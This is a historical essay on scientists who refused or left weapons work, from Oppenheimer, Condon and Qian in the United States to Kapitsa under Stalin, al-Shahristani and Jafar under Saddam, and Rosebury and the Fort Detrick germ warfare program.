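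In 1947, after a short stay at Harvard, Wilson became director of Cornell's Laboratory of Nuclear Studies, where he and his colleagues built four accelerators in twenty years. He then built the National Accelerator Laboratory in Illinois, now called Fermilab, on time and under budget (McDaniel and Silverman, *Robert Rathbun Wilson*, 2001). When a senator asked him in 1969 whether its accelerator would contribute to national security, Wilson answered that it had nothing directly to do with defending the country "except to make it worth defending".

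Physicists like Wilson had left weapons work, but the country could still have called on their skills in an emergency. Wilson's laboratory at Cornell sent its annual reports to the Office of Naval Research. The historian John Heilbron, whom Schweber cites, has argued that the AEC paid for a giant accelerator at Berkeley partly to keep an experienced engineering staff together in case of war.

### Leo Szilard's move to biology

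Leo Szilard moved from physics to biology. In 1947 he took a summer course on viruses that infect bacteria, held at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York. He then set up a laboratory at the University of Chicago with Aaron Novick, a chemist from the Manhattan Project. In 1950 they described the chemostat, a vessel that biologists still use to keep bacteria growing at a steady rate by feeding them continuously.

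Szilard had thought of moving into biology in 1933, before the idea of a nuclear chain reaction distracted him, so his later move need not have been penance for the bomb. He also had little weapons work to give up. Groves, who had wanted to intern him as an enemy alien in 1942, was unlikely to keep him on in peacetime.

Szilard also continued to take part in the debate over the bomb. In October 1947 he warned the US attorney general that if the present trend continued for six months, events would probably escape the control of both the American and Soviet governments. He kept his university post and spent the rest of his life working in biology and campaigning for arms control.

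### Edward Condon and Congress

The government did punish Condon and Oppenheimer, who, unlike Wiener and Wilson, held official posts while opposing parts of official policy. It also punished Bohm, Peters and Qian, whose cases come later. They had neither refused weapons work nor advised against it, but officials suspected them of communism.

After the war Condon became director of the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, and helped draft the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control. In 1947 J. Parnell Thomas, a Republican congressman who had bitterly fought that law, became chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities (HUAC), which hunted for communists. On March 1, 1948, the committee called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security".

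The evidence against Condon was thin. HUAC pointed out that his AEC clearance was still pending, but the delay was only due to a backlog. It quoted an FBI letter saying that he had been in contact with an alleged spy, but left out the next sentence, which said there was no evidence that the contacts had to do with spying. Wang does not mention his 1943 resignation from Los Alamos in her account of the charges. She explains that the committee's real grievance was his support for scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union. The publicity was also useful to HUAC, which was asking Congress to double its budget to $200,000.

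After Representative J. Parnell Thomas's committee called the physicist Edward Condon a weak link in atomic security in 1948, about 150 scientists, including nine Nobel laureates, endorsed a dinner in his honor. The AEC granted his clearance that summer, and in September President Truman appeared on a platform with him. Thomas later went to prison for padding his payroll.

But other congressmen revived the charges in 1951, and Condon left government that August for a well-paid job at Corning Glass Works. In 1954 he needed a clearance for a Navy project there. He received it in June, but the secretary of the Navy revoked it in October, after a newspaper reported the clearance. Vice President Nixon, who was campaigning, publicly took credit for the revocation. Condon had already passed four reviews, and in December he refused to face a fifth.

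Edward Condon's troubles continued when he looked for a university post. New York University made him an offer and then withdrew it, amid rumors that hiring him would cost it federal money. At the University of Pennsylvania, a trustee who was also the new Navy secretary blocked his permanent appointment. In 1956 he became chairman of physics at Washington University in St. Louis, where Arthur Compton had regularly hired people with similar troubles. Wang judges that Condon's career survived but that he suffered greatly, and a former student said he was never again "quite the same cheerful, carefree man".

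### The FBI and the opponents of the hydrogen bomb

The FBI investigated many of the physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb. *The G-Men and the H-Bomb* (Schneir and Schneir, 1983), an article based on FBI files, lists Bethe, Weisskopf and Feynman among the bureau's espionage suspects. Some of the evidence was absurd. In July 1950 agents searched the home of Alfred Sarant, an acquaintance of the convicted spy Julius Rosenberg, and found that Bethe had given the family's new baby a silver present. The bureau then investigated Bethe. None of the reports contained evidence of a crime.

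Schneir and Schneir suggest that fear of the FBI may explain why the physicists' opposition faded so quickly. Strauss hoped for something like this when he told the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, in February 1950 that publishing what was known about Fuchs would make many of his fellow scientists "very careful of what they say publicly". However, the bureau also described Teller and Alvarez, who both wanted the bomb, as excellent suspects, so it was not simply targeting opponents. Intimidation may have discouraged public protest, but the Korean War better explains why Bethe returned to weapons work.

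### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the AEC, which Strauss now chaired, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and made 24 allegations against him. He could either give up his clearance and his advisory role or defend himself before a board (Jaeggli, 2022, *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*), and he chose the hearing.

Most of the allegations against Oppenheimer concerned communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s. The last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, kept opposing it after Truman's decision, and helped persuade other scientists not to work on it. This came close to treating his advice, and other people's refusals, as evidence that he was a security risk. Wilson thought the real cause was older. He believed Oppenheimer had offended the Air Force by supporting work on battlefield atomic weapons, and that the hydrogen bomb merely "added fuel".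 Wilson had no direct knowledge of those disputes and was repeating what physicists said at the time.

The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer on May 27, 1954, and the AEC upheld the decision four to one on June 29, according to Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026). The board's majority accepted that he was loyal but found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing enough to raise doubts about him. The AEC's majority denied that his opinions on the weapon had mattered. It relied on his associations and his character, especially his lies to security officers in 1943 about a friend who had sounded him out on passing information to the Soviet Union. The AEC had an obvious interest in denying that it punished scientists for their advice, but Oppenheimer had admitted lying.

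Oppenheimer lost his influence in Washington but remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study until 1966. At Los Alamos, 494 staff members signed a petition on his behalf. The American Physical Society, whose president that year was Bethe, had prepared statements for either outcome. Wilson recalled being struck that no scientific advisers resigned in protest and that others filled Oppenheimer's place almost instantly. In 2022 the US energy secretary formally annulled the decision against him.

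### Whether staying inside cost more

A comparison of Oppenheimer with Wilson suggests that the government punished physicists who dissented from inside weapons work more severely than those who stayed out. This may be because withdrawing a clearance, though a simple penalty, does little harm to someone who has decided not to depend on one.

Most of the dissenters inside the government escaped punishment. Of the eight members of the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee who had opposed the hydrogen bomb, only Oppenheimer lost his clearance. Rabi succeeded him as the committee's chairman, and Conant became the top American official in West Germany.

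Physicists who had been communists came under pressure even after they left weapons work. Philip Morrison left Los Alamos for Cornell and campaigned for disarmament. A Senate subcommittee questioned him in 1953, and his university pressed him to be less outspoken. Frank Oppenheimer, J. Robert Oppenheimer's brother, lost his post at the University of Minnesota in 1949 because he had lied about belonging to the Communist Party. The physicist Robert Wilson tried to bring him to Cornell, but Frank did not return to physics research until 1959.

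Suspected communism therefore predicted punishment better than whether someone stayed in weapons work or left it. But it does not fully explain Robert Oppenheimer's case, because the AEC had reviewed most of his associations in 1947 and cleared him. His past made him vulnerable, but his enemies might well not have used it against him if he had given the advice they wanted.

These cases are too few to settle the matter, especially as nearly all of the men were eminent. Condon could call on nine Nobel laureates for support, while a junior physicist whom a laboratory quietly refused a clearance might have had nobody. We also cannot count the people who shared Oppenheimer's views, saw what happened to him and kept quiet.

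### Bohm, Peters and Qian abroad

David Bohm was one of the Oppenheimer students whom security officers kept out of Los Alamos during the war. In 1949 he refused to answer HUAC's questions about communists at Berkeley. A grand jury indicted him for contempt of Congress, and Princeton University, where he taught, suspended him. A court acquitted him in 1951, but Princeton did not renew his contract. That October he took a post at the University of São Paulo in Brazil. American officials there confiscated his passport and would return it only for a trip home, so he became a Brazilian citizen to be able to travel. He later worked in Israel and Britain. He is best known for a new interpretation of quantum mechanics.

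Bernard Peters, another former student of Oppenheimer's, had been a prisoner in the Nazi concentration camp at Dachau. In June 1949 Oppenheimer told HUAC in a closed session that Peters had been a member of the German Communist Party, which Peters denied. A newspaper in Rochester, New York, where Peters taught, soon printed parts of the testimony. Condon wrote to Oppenheimer that he seemed to think he could buy immunity for himself "by turning informer". Bethe and Weisskopf urged Oppenheimer to put things right, and he published a partial retraction.

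According to AIP's *Oppenheimer–Condon–Peters* (2025), the University of Rochester supported Peters and soon promoted him. But the State Department made it hard for him to travel, which he needed to do for his research on cosmic rays. In 1951 he moved to the Tata Institute in India, and in 1959 to Denmark, where he ended his career as director of the national space research institute.

Qian Xuesen was a much greater loss to American weapons research. Born in China, he came to the United States as a student in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which developed rockets for the Army. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship. The following year the FBI accused him of belonging to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied, and the military withdrew his clearance. He could no longer do much of his work and decided to go back to China.

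The government then would not let Qian Xuesen leave the country. Customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officers locked him up for two weeks. The authorities ordered his deportation but kept him in the Los Angeles area for five years, so that what he knew would go out of date. During that time he wrote *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954), a textbook that applied Wiener's ideas to the control of machines, including rockets. He finally left in September 1955, while American and Chinese diplomats were negotiating over prisoners.

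In 1956 Qian took charge of China's new missile research academy. China launched its first ballistic missile in 1960 and fired one with a nuclear warhead in 1966. The first missile was a copy of a Soviet one, and Soviet engineers had supplied the plans and much of the training, but Qian was one of the few people in China who knew how to organize a large rocket program. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to stop him from leaving the United States, later called his treatment there the stupidest thing the country had ever done.

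All three men moved because they had been excluded. None had refused to work on weapons, and Qian would probably have kept working for the American military if it had let him. Wiener, Wilson and Szilard, by contrast, stayed in the United States and taught. Rotblat took what he knew to Britain, but Britain had been a partner in the project. The clearest exception is Joan Hinton, a young physicist who had worked on reactors at Los Alamos. Horrified by Hiroshima, she gave up physics and moved to China in 1948. An American admiral later accused her of helping the Chinese build a bomb, but she spent most of her life there breeding cows and designing dairy machinery.

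## Refusing a bomb project in Stalin's Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's Iraq

Scientists in Stalin's Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's Iraq risked torture and death, while American physicists who fell out with their government could lose a clearance, a job or a passport but rarely went to prison. Pyotr Kapitsa, a Soviet physicist, asked Stalin in 1945 to release him from the committee that ran the atomic bomb project, and was removed as head of his institute the next year. Hussain al-Shahristani, an Iraqi nuclear chemist, refused to build a bomb for Saddam and spent eleven years in captivity. His friend Jafar Dhia Jafar was also detained for supporting him, but then agreed to lead the weapons program.

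### Kapitsa's letters to Stalin

Kapitsa had already experienced the Soviet state's power over scientists in 1934, when the authorities refused to let him leave the country after a visit home. He had worked in Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford for thirteen years. He considered giving up physics for physiology, but officials objected. They built him the Institute of Physical Problems in Moscow and paid Cambridge £30,000 for equipment from his old laboratory. At the institute, he discovered that liquid helium flows without friction at very low temperatures. During the war he ran a government department that produced oxygen for industry by a method he had invented, and in the spring of 1945 he received the country's highest civilian honor, Hero of Socialist Labor.

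After Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police since 1938, chaired it. The only scientists among its nine members were Kapitsa and Igor Kurchatov, who directed the research. Kapitsa soon fell out with Beria, who was also trying to install a rival, M. K. Sukov, as Kapitsa's deputy in the oxygen department.

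On October 3, 1945, Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was rude to scientists. He wrote that emperors had once had a patriarch beside them, and that the state would sooner or later have to give scientists that rank. As this was not yet possible, he asked to leave the bomb project, but Stalin did not reply.

Kapitsa's second letter, of November 25, dealt mainly with how to build the bomb. He wanted a two-year plan, one route instead of several, and a single person in command with a small council of advisers. He also wanted administrators' orders to require a scientist's signature. He thought the project should look for a cheaper and quicker method than the American one. He compared Beria to a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score, and added in a postscript that Beria should see the letter. He asked again to be released, because he felt responsible for the whole project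 but had "no power to do things my way".

Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, suspects that Kapitsa's requests to resign were partly rhetorical, meant to tell Stalin that Kapitsa could run the project better. The historian David Holloway, reviewing the published letters in The New York Review of Books, found that in them Kapitsa opposed Beria's management and the policy of copying the United States, but not a Soviet bomb. By Holloway's account, Beria spread the story that Kapitsa had refused to work on the bomb to make Kapitsa look unpatriotic. Some people in the West later took the story as evidence of a moral stand.

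Stating a moral objection in a letter to Stalin would have been dangerous, so Kapitsa may have had one even though he didn't mention it. But he also explained how to get the weapon sooner, which he had no need to do if he only wanted to escape. During his later disgrace he worked on energy beams for shooting down aircraft and missiles, and tried to interest politicians in the military value of his research. The Kapitza Institute's *Pyotr Leonidovich Kapitza* states that he "refused to work on nuclear weapons development under Beria", which is fair if "under Beria" is read as limiting what he refused. He had already sat on the committee for about three months, so he quit rather than refused at the outset, and he did so after trying and failing to set conditions.

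Kapitsa also refused defense research more broadly, Stalin's successor Nikita Khrushchev recalls in *Troubles with Intellectuals*, an excerpt from his memoirs in Time. When Khrushchev asked him to do such research, Kapitsa said that scientists, like artists, wanted people to talk about their work, but a scientist who did secret research disappeared from print. "I want to be famous," he said. Khrushchev was relying on memory, and Kapitsa may have thought vanity a safer excuse than conscience. If the account is accurate, Kapitsa objected to secrecy more than to weapons, at least by the 1950s.

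### Dismissal and the country house

Stalin released Kapitsa from the bomb committee in December 1945 but left him in charge of oxygen production. The following month Stalin met Beria and Kurchatov to discuss the project. Kurchatov's notes include a question about how useful Kapitsa's work was and doubts about whether Kapitsa and three other leading physicists were working for the good of the country.

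In April 1946 Stalin sent Kapitsa a friendly note, the only one he ever wrote to him, suggesting they might meet. According to Holloway, Beria was alarmed and asked for permission to arrest Kapitsa. Stalin answered, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him."

Kapitsa was attacked through his oxygen work. In April 1946 a government commission reported favorably on his latest machine, with minor criticisms. In May the government ordered the commission to review his whole program and added new members, including three engineers whom Kapitsa considered his scientific opponents. A month later the commission concluded that German equipment was more economical. On August 17 a government decree removed Kapitsa from both the oxygen department and his institute. Sukov took over the department, and the physicist Anatolii Aleksandrov became director of the institute. Kozhevnikov found no document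 proving that Beria was behind Kapitsa's fall, but thinks it likely.

Kapitsa's Moscow home stood on the institute's grounds, so he moved to his country house outside the city. He kept his position and salary as a member of the Academy of Sciences and taught at Moscow University until January 1950, so several accounts are not quite right to describe the seven years after the move as house arrest. He lost the university job officially because he did too little teaching, but apparently because he had missed the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday.

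He built a laboratory at the house with his sons' help. Friends called it the Hut of Physical Problems, because the Russian words for "hut" and "institute" begin with the same letter. According to Bonolis's *Pyotr Kapitsa*, he began with mechanics and the flow of liquids, which he could study with simple equipment. In the late 1940s he turned to powerful microwave generators. When he put a flask of helium in the beam from one, the gas glowed brightly and the flask's quartz walls melted. He concluded that microwaves could heat a plasma, a gas of charged particles, to very high temperatures, and he later applied the idea to controlled fusion research.

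Stalin died in March 1953, and Beria's rivals arrested him that summer. Kapitsa wrote to the new premier, Georgii Malenkov, on July 22 to ask for his old status back, and in August the Academy recognized his home laboratory as one of its own. The physicist Lev Landau, whom Kapitsa had helped free from prison in 1939, organized an appeal to Malenkov by leading physicists, according to *Kapitsa (or Kapitza), Petr Leonidovich*. Kapitsa became director of his institute again in January 1955. Three years later the government withdrew the report against his oxygen process, but it did not let him travel to the West until 1965. He never returned to his research on liquid helium, which won him a Nobel Prize in 1978.

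### Why Kapitsa survived

Stone (1994) claims that Kapitsa was the only Russian atomic scientist who could avoid building the bomb without dire consequences. The claim is hard to prove, because a less famous scientist who refused might have disappeared without leaving a record. But it raises the question of why Kapitsa was treated so leniently.

Kapitsa's international reputation may have helped protect him. He was a fellow of the Royal Society with influential friends in Britain, and his arrest would have embarrassed the Soviet government abroad. However, his fame had not persuaded Stalin to let him return to Cambridge in 1934, and Landau was already one of the country's two best theorists, in Kapitsa's opinion, when the police arrested him in 1938. Khrushchev later saw Kapitsa's foreign friends as a reason to keep him at home, in case he let slip how few atomic weapons the country had.

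Stalin's personal interest in Kapitsa is a better-documented explanation. Stalin read Kapitsa's letters to him, and Malenkov told Kapitsa in 1950 that Stalin also read the ones addressed to Malenkov. Holloway suggests that Stalin may have enjoyed the letters, or wanted to show Beria who was in charge. Kapitsa had also earned much credit through his wartime work. These reasons are compatible, and Stalin gave none in his remark to Beria.

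### Hussain al-Shahristani's refusal

Shahristani also believed that his value to the state would protect him. He had a doctorate from Toronto, and by 1979 he was chief scientific adviser to Saddam Hussein, who became president that July. He told Fisk (1997), in *Iraq's chamber of horrors*, that Saddam came to the Atomic Energy Organisation in Baghdad that year and ordered its scientists to start work on nuclear weapons. When Shahristani protested that this would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to acquire such weapons, Saddam replied, "You are a scientist; I am a politician."

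Shahristani may have been arrested for reasons other than that protest, although short accounts often suggest it was the cause. He was a devout Shia Muslim, and the regime was arresting and executing Shias because it feared Iran's revolution would spread. He had criticized the arrests and executions at meetings, knowing Saddam would hear of it. On December 4, 1979, security officers called him out of a board meeting and handcuffed him. They said a detained man had named him as a contact, and accused him of religious activities, which they considered opposition to the government.

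They tortured him for 22 days, hanging him by his arms and giving him electric shocks. According to The Irish Times' *Two survivors who witnessed Saddam's brutality*, they took care not to leave permanent marks because they hoped he would return to nuclear work.

Shahristani's clearest refusal came some months later, when he was already a prisoner. The authorities moved him to a comfortable villa, where Saddam's half-brother Barzan told him that Iraq needed an atomic bomb to give it "a long arm to reshape the Middle East". Barzan asked him to go back to work and said that anyone who would not serve his country did not deserve to live. Shahristani refused and went back to Abu Ghraib prison, where he spent most of the next decade in solitary confinement.

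Most of what we know about these conversations comes from Shahristani, who described them many years later as an exile and an enemy of the regime. We can't tell how much he objected to the bomb itself and how much to giving one to Saddam. He didn't object to nuclear technology in general, since he had recently helped to buy two research reactors from France. But it is hard to doubt his sincerity, because by his account he could have left prison by saying yes.

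His family also suffered for his refusal. Armed intelligence officers moved into their house, and Bernice was not allowed to see him until 39 days after his arrest. She recognized his jacket before she recognized him. He wished she would take their two children abroad, which would have made his imprisonment easier to bear, but she would not leave while he was alive.

He escaped during the Gulf War in a stolen security police car. The Irish Times dates this to February 14, 1991, while the Mail & Guardian's *From prisoner to prime minister* (2004) puts it in March. February is more likely, because he told Fisk that he got away during the air raids on Baghdad, which ended that month. By then he had been held for a little over eleven years. The accounts also differ on whether a guard or a fellow prisoner helped him. He drove north with his family, briefly joined the Kurdish uprising and crossed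 into Iran, where he and Bernice ran a charity for Iraqi refugees. After the American invasion of 2003 he returned to Iraq and became oil minister.

### Jafar Dhia Jafar's cooperation

Jafar was in the director's office at the nuclear research center when a call came that the secret police were on their way to see Shahristani. *The Achilles Trap* (Coll, 2024) describes the two as good friends, both 37, who had traveled to France together to arrange the reactor purchase. Jafar also came from a Shia family and had a foreign wife. He was a physicist with a British doctorate and a flat in London, and was not especially religious.

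Jafar was also detained after he supported his friend. Imad Khadduri, a colleague in the nuclear program, said in an interview published by MEMRI, a group that translates Middle Eastern media, that the regime held Jafar under house arrest for 18 months. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed the larger French reactor before it had started working. Khadduri believes the raid made Saddam commit fully to a weapons program. Saddam then released Jafar to lead it.

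Jafar may have suffered worse than house arrest. Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi nuclear scientist, writes in his memoir that the regime jailed two colleagues for expressing doubts about the nuclear program. He says guards beat one of them every day for ten years and tortured other prisoners in front of the second man in his cell. The two are probably Shahristani and Jafar. But Shahristani has never described ten years of daily beatings, so Hamza's account of Jafar's treatment may also be unreliable.

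In his own account, published in 2004, Jafar dates the quest for nuclear weapons to the Israeli raid, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005). This conflicts with Shahristani's memory of an order in 1979. Khadduri's statement that Iraq had been "testing the waters" since 1974 could reconcile the two. Each man also had an interest in his own date, since an early order gives Shahristani an order to refuse and a late start lets Jafar present the program as a response to an attack.

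Jafar had a patriotic reason to cooperate after the raid, but his 18 months in detention were a more obvious reason. He had also seen what happened to a friend who refused. We do not know which of these influenced him most, and he may not have known himself.

Shahristani and Jafar had similar careers and faced the same dictator, but two cases are too few to show who will resist under torture and who will not. Shahristani said that faith and conviction sustained him, and faith is one of the clearest differences between the two men. But the regime also treated them differently. It accused Shahristani of belonging to a religious opposition that it was trying to destroy, whereas Jafar had only defended a colleague. The two men faced the decision at different times as well, since Barzan seems to have made his offer to Shahristani before the Israeli raid.

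### Whether the refusals slowed either program

Kapitsa's departure does not appear to have delayed the Soviet bomb. The first test took place in August 1949, less than four years after he left the committee. He specialized in low-temperature rather than nuclear physics, and the project already had Kurchatov. Yuli Khariton, who headed the Soviet equivalent of Los Alamos, had trained in Cambridge with Kapitsa's help. The project could also work from stolen American plans.

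The Soviet project's organization made individual scientists easier to replace. Kurchatov pursued several methods of producing bomb material at once, and the project often gave the same task to two separate groups. Kozhevnikov suggests that Beria may have wanted this duplication to keep the scientists dependent on him. Kapitsa considered it wasteful. A single, cheaper route might have saved time, but it might also have failed. Kapitsa's dismissal probably did more harm to Soviet oxygen production than to the bomb project, because the government removed the inventor of an oxygen process that much of the world later adopted.

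In Iraq, the program grew without Shahristani. Jafar said at the launch of his memoir, according to Fox News, that about 8,000 people were working on it directly or indirectly by the end of 1990. He estimated that Iraq was then three years from a bomb, give or take a year, and blamed the invasion of Kuwait for ending the effort. If he was right, Shahristani would have had to speed up the program by about three years to give Saddam a bomb before the Gulf War. One nuclear chemist probably could not have done that, though nobody has studied the question closely.

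Saddam may have caused a longer delay himself by locking up two of his best nuclear scientists before the Israeli raid. Only Jafar returned to the program, and he then led its scientific work for about a decade.

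## Scientists who left the American biological weapons program, 1945 to 1969

Biologists who left the American biological weapons program risked far less than Kapitsa and Shahristani did. Most returned to universities, and many continued to advise the Army. Theodor Rosebury, who became the program's best-known critic, may have lost one job because of his criticism, but he remained free and was able to continue in his profession.

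The program was centered at Camp Detrick, near Frederick, Maryland, which the Army began building in April 1943 and renamed Fort Detrick in 1956. Its scientists studied how to grow anthrax and other germs in bulk and spread them through the air. *Peace or Pestilence* (Rosebury, 1949) reports that the whole project had nearly 3,900 staff at its wartime peak, of whom only about 100 were civilians. The rest were in the Army or Navy and could not simply resign.

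### Theodor Rosebury's war

Rosebury studied the bacteria of the mouth at Columbia University's dental school. He was a left-wing antifascist who badly wanted to help in the war, but the Army Dental Corps turned him down because he had spent his career in research. He also worried that German bacteriologists might be working on germ weapons. In 1942 he wrote a ninety-page report on such weapons with the immunologist Elvin Kabat and a medical student, Martin Boldt, using only published sources. They suggested that the most promising weapons were germs notorious for causing unexplained infections in laboratory workers.

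The report reached a group of scientists who were secretly advising the government on the same question, and all three men ended up in the program. Rosebury directed research on airborne infection at Detrick. He nearly died after catching psittacosis, a disease people usually get from birds, in the laboratory (Vogel, *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War*, 2021).

Rosebury was back at Columbia by 1946. He had joined to fight fascism, the war was over, and he left when many others did. There is no sign that he resigned in protest, but he thought the growing hostility toward the Soviet Union was unnecessary, and former colleagues told him that the research at Detrick would be permanent. He decided that the public needed to know about it.

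### What secrecy let him write

Scientists who had worked at Detrick needed official clearance to publish anything about it, and Rosebury had no hope of getting clearance for an open discussion of the program. Instead, he sought to publish the 1942 report unchanged, since he had written it before he knew any secrets. Officials were slow to respond and asked him not to mention his connection with the Army, but concluded that they could not legally stop him. The report appeared in the *Journal of Immunology* in 1947.

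Much of the hostility came from other scientists. A dean at Columbia threatened to dismiss Rosebury and Kabat if they published, then relented. J. Howard Mueller, a Harvard bacteriologist, lobbied to have them fired. Walter Nungester, who had worked at Detrick, thought articles like theirs "should be nipped in the bud". Vogel explains that these men wanted to keep germ warfare out of politics and objected to Rosebury because he was an expert whom people would believe.

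Also in 1947, Rosebury published *Experimental Air-Borne Infection*, a technical account of 22 months' work by his team at Detrick, containing laboratory results that the censors had agreed to release. Time's *Germs for World War III?* compared it to the Smyth Report, the government's 1945 account of how it had made the atomic bomb. The comparison was too generous, because the Smyth Report was an official history meant to inform the public. Rosebury did not think his book met the need for such a history, and two years later he was still complaining about "a few rather niggardly official handouts".

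Rosebury's *Peace or Pestilence* begins with an imaginary epidemic in St. Louis that kills more than 4,000 people in five days, while a congressman blames the Russians. Rosebury promised that the book contained no military secrets and that every fact came from an unrestricted source. He used official press releases, newspaper stories, his own 1942 report and about 150 scientific papers, most of which had no obvious link to weapons except that their authors worked at Camp Detrick. He argued that any foreign agent would already have read the papers with interest, so Americans might as well know what was in them.

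Rosebury's work at Detrick gave him authority but also limited what he could say. Unlike an outsider, he could not speculate freely, because a correct guess might look like a leak. He therefore needed a published source even for things he had done himself. Because an earlier book of his had cited a colleague's private communication about one line of experiments he had led, he could mention that the experiments existed, but nothing else about them. The rules also gave him some protection, since nobody could easily accuse him of revealing what the Army had already cleared. The CIA investigated his books and found that they did not fall under any espionage or security law.

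The authorities also discouraged Rosebury informally. In the summer of 1950 a United Nations official hired him to list everything that known germ warfare laboratories had published. Within weeks an unofficial letter warned that such a list would be "both dangerous and misleading", and that Rosebury's past access to secrets might cause trouble. Rosebury advised the UN to drop the project, and it did. The list would have contained only papers available in libraries, but together they would have shown a good deal about the work at Detrick.

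Around the end of that year Rosebury resigned from Columbia. Nobody has established why, so his resignation suggests, but does not show, that he suffered for speaking out. In 1951 he moved to Washington University in St. Louis, which later also hired Edward Condon. He continued to work on the microbes that normally live in and on the human body, and in 1969 published a popular book about them, *Life on Man*. For most of the 1950s he kept quiet about weapons. In 1954 he remarked that a book like *Peace or Pestilence* "could hardly be written or published today".

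Rosebury returned to the subject in 1959, when Rotblat invited him to a Pugwash meeting on chemical and biological weapons. He thought the other participants were amateurs, though his own inside knowledge was by then more than a decade old. He came to think that Pugwash was too fond of technical solutions to a political problem, and preferred to speak to students, churches and peace groups. Late in 1968 he lectured in Frederick to about 350 people, including old friends from Detrick.

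### The death of Frank Olson

Frank Olson, a bacteriologist at Detrick, worked in a division that developed covert uses of germs and cooperated with the CIA. In November 1953, the CIA chemist Sidney Gottlieb secretly gave LSD to Olson and several other men at a meeting in rural Maryland. Olson became distressed over the following days and reportedly told his superior that he wanted to leave his job. The CIA took him to New York to see a doctor. On November 28, nine days after the drugging, he fell to his death from a window of the Hotel Statler, where he was sharing a room with a CIA officer.

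The government described Olson's death as suicide and did not tell his family about the LSD. In 1975 a presidential commission revealed the experiment. President Ford apologized to the family, and Congress later paid them $750,000. Official inquiries established that the CIA drugged Olson without his consent and concealed it for over twenty years, but they did not find that anyone had killed him.

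Olson's family came to believe that the CIA had murdered him for fear that he would reveal what he knew, though this has never been proved. In 1994 they had his body exhumed, and the forensic scientist who led the examination thought a head injury suggested a blow before the fall. Prosecutors in Manhattan reopened the case but charged nobody. In 2013 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by his sons because of the earlier settlement and the time that had passed.

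Olson's death, whatever its cause, is weak evidence about the risks of quitting. He had not left the program, and he reportedly asked to leave only after Gottlieb had drugged him and the other men as a group. The LSD was therefore not a punishment for asking, and it may have caused his wish to leave. Even if the family is right, the supposed motive was fear of what Olson might reveal about the CIA. Rosebury and many others left Detrick unharmed, including some who criticized it in public.

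### The microbiologists' dispute

Few American microbiologists said they shared Rosebury's views. Their professional body, the American Society for Microbiology, had a committee that advised Detrick, and the committee's members needed security clearances. Twelve of the society's presidents between 1951 and 1970 had worked for or advised the weapons program. Riley Housewright, president in 1966, was Detrick's scientific director.

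The Vietnam War drew wider attention to this connection. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides there, and thousands of people signed a petition against chemical and biological weapons. In January 1967 the journalist Elinor Langer described the society's advisory committee in *Science*. Many members had never heard of the committee, although its existence was not a secret. Alvin Clark, a Berkeley microbiologist who led the society's Northern California branch, invited Housewright to take part in a public discussion that would include the ethics of germ warfare. Housewright declined, and wrote privately that he saw no point in sending a "sacrificial goat" to face a biased audience.

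That May, protesters forced a vote at the society's annual meeting on abolishing the committee, and lost by roughly ten to one. The California branch then called a special meeting for November 11 to consider the society's "involvement in preparations for biological warfare", as the American Society for Microbiology's *Newsletter* (1967) put it. Most people there asked whether an open scientific society with some foreign members should have a committee that required clearances, but did not want to judge whether the research was moral. They voted to ask the national society to disband the committee.

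Later that month the advisory committee voted unanimously to recommend its own abolition, but its members had different reasons. Its chairman, James Moulder, did not think the society should have a standing committee for any government agency. Others supported Detrick and complained that a committee meeting two days a year had no influence.

In May 1968 the society's leaders accepted the recommendation. The president, Salvador Luria, an outspoken opponent of biological weapons, praised the decision as an ethical stand. Many members were furious because they or their colleagues had worked at Detrick or received money from it. Members at a business meeting voted 172 to 58 to restore the committee. Luria explained that he had spoken only for himself, and he arranged for the society's wider council to vote by mail. The council confirmed the committee's abolition that summer.

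Ending the committee was a much smaller step than refusing to do weapons research. The members who ended it could not agree to condemn Detrick, and they succeeded only after they stopped talking about ethics. In the same year, 16 of the 20 scientists whom Detrick had invited to speak at a genetics symposium withdrew after colleagues protested. That was closer to a collective refusal, though nobody had asked them to work on weapons and giving up a lecture was a small sacrifice. Detrick found substitutes and held the symposium.

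By the 1969 annual meeting, the protesters were attacking germ warfare research itself. The organizers included the young virologists David Baltimore and Alice Huang. They estimated that over 400 people came to hear Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who was campaigning against biological weapons. According to Berns (1995), the controversy subsided in 1970, when the society's council approved a statement on non-secrecy and free movement in research.

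### Nixon's decision and Detrick's staff

On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up offensive biological weapons. His officials had concluded that the weapons had little military use, that developing them might help smaller countries acquire a cheap means of mass killing, and that nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack. Army leaders had at first wanted to expand the biological program, but they offered to give it up to protect their chemical weapons.

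There is no evidence that the program was short of scientists. It had lasted more than twenty years after Rosebury left, and Detrick still had nearly 1,500 employees. Vogel argues that public protest made the government review the program, while scientists with access to officials helped persuade it that the weapons were not worth having. Meselson both spoke at protests and served on a panel that advised the White House. Vogel's argument is plausible, but the critics' task was also unusually easy because the government could do without these weapons. Protest on the same scale might have achieved much less against nuclear weapons.

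Far more people left weapons research because of Nixon's announcement than for reasons of conscience. The microbiologists' society, many of whose members worked at Detrick, quickly endorsed the decision and began lobbying to save their jobs. Health officials were reluctant to take over such an expensive site, and hundreds of people left during 1970 while the government was deciding what to do with it. Housewright resigned that July and joined Microbiological Associates, a Maryland company that sold tissue cultures and diagnostic tests to federal agencies.

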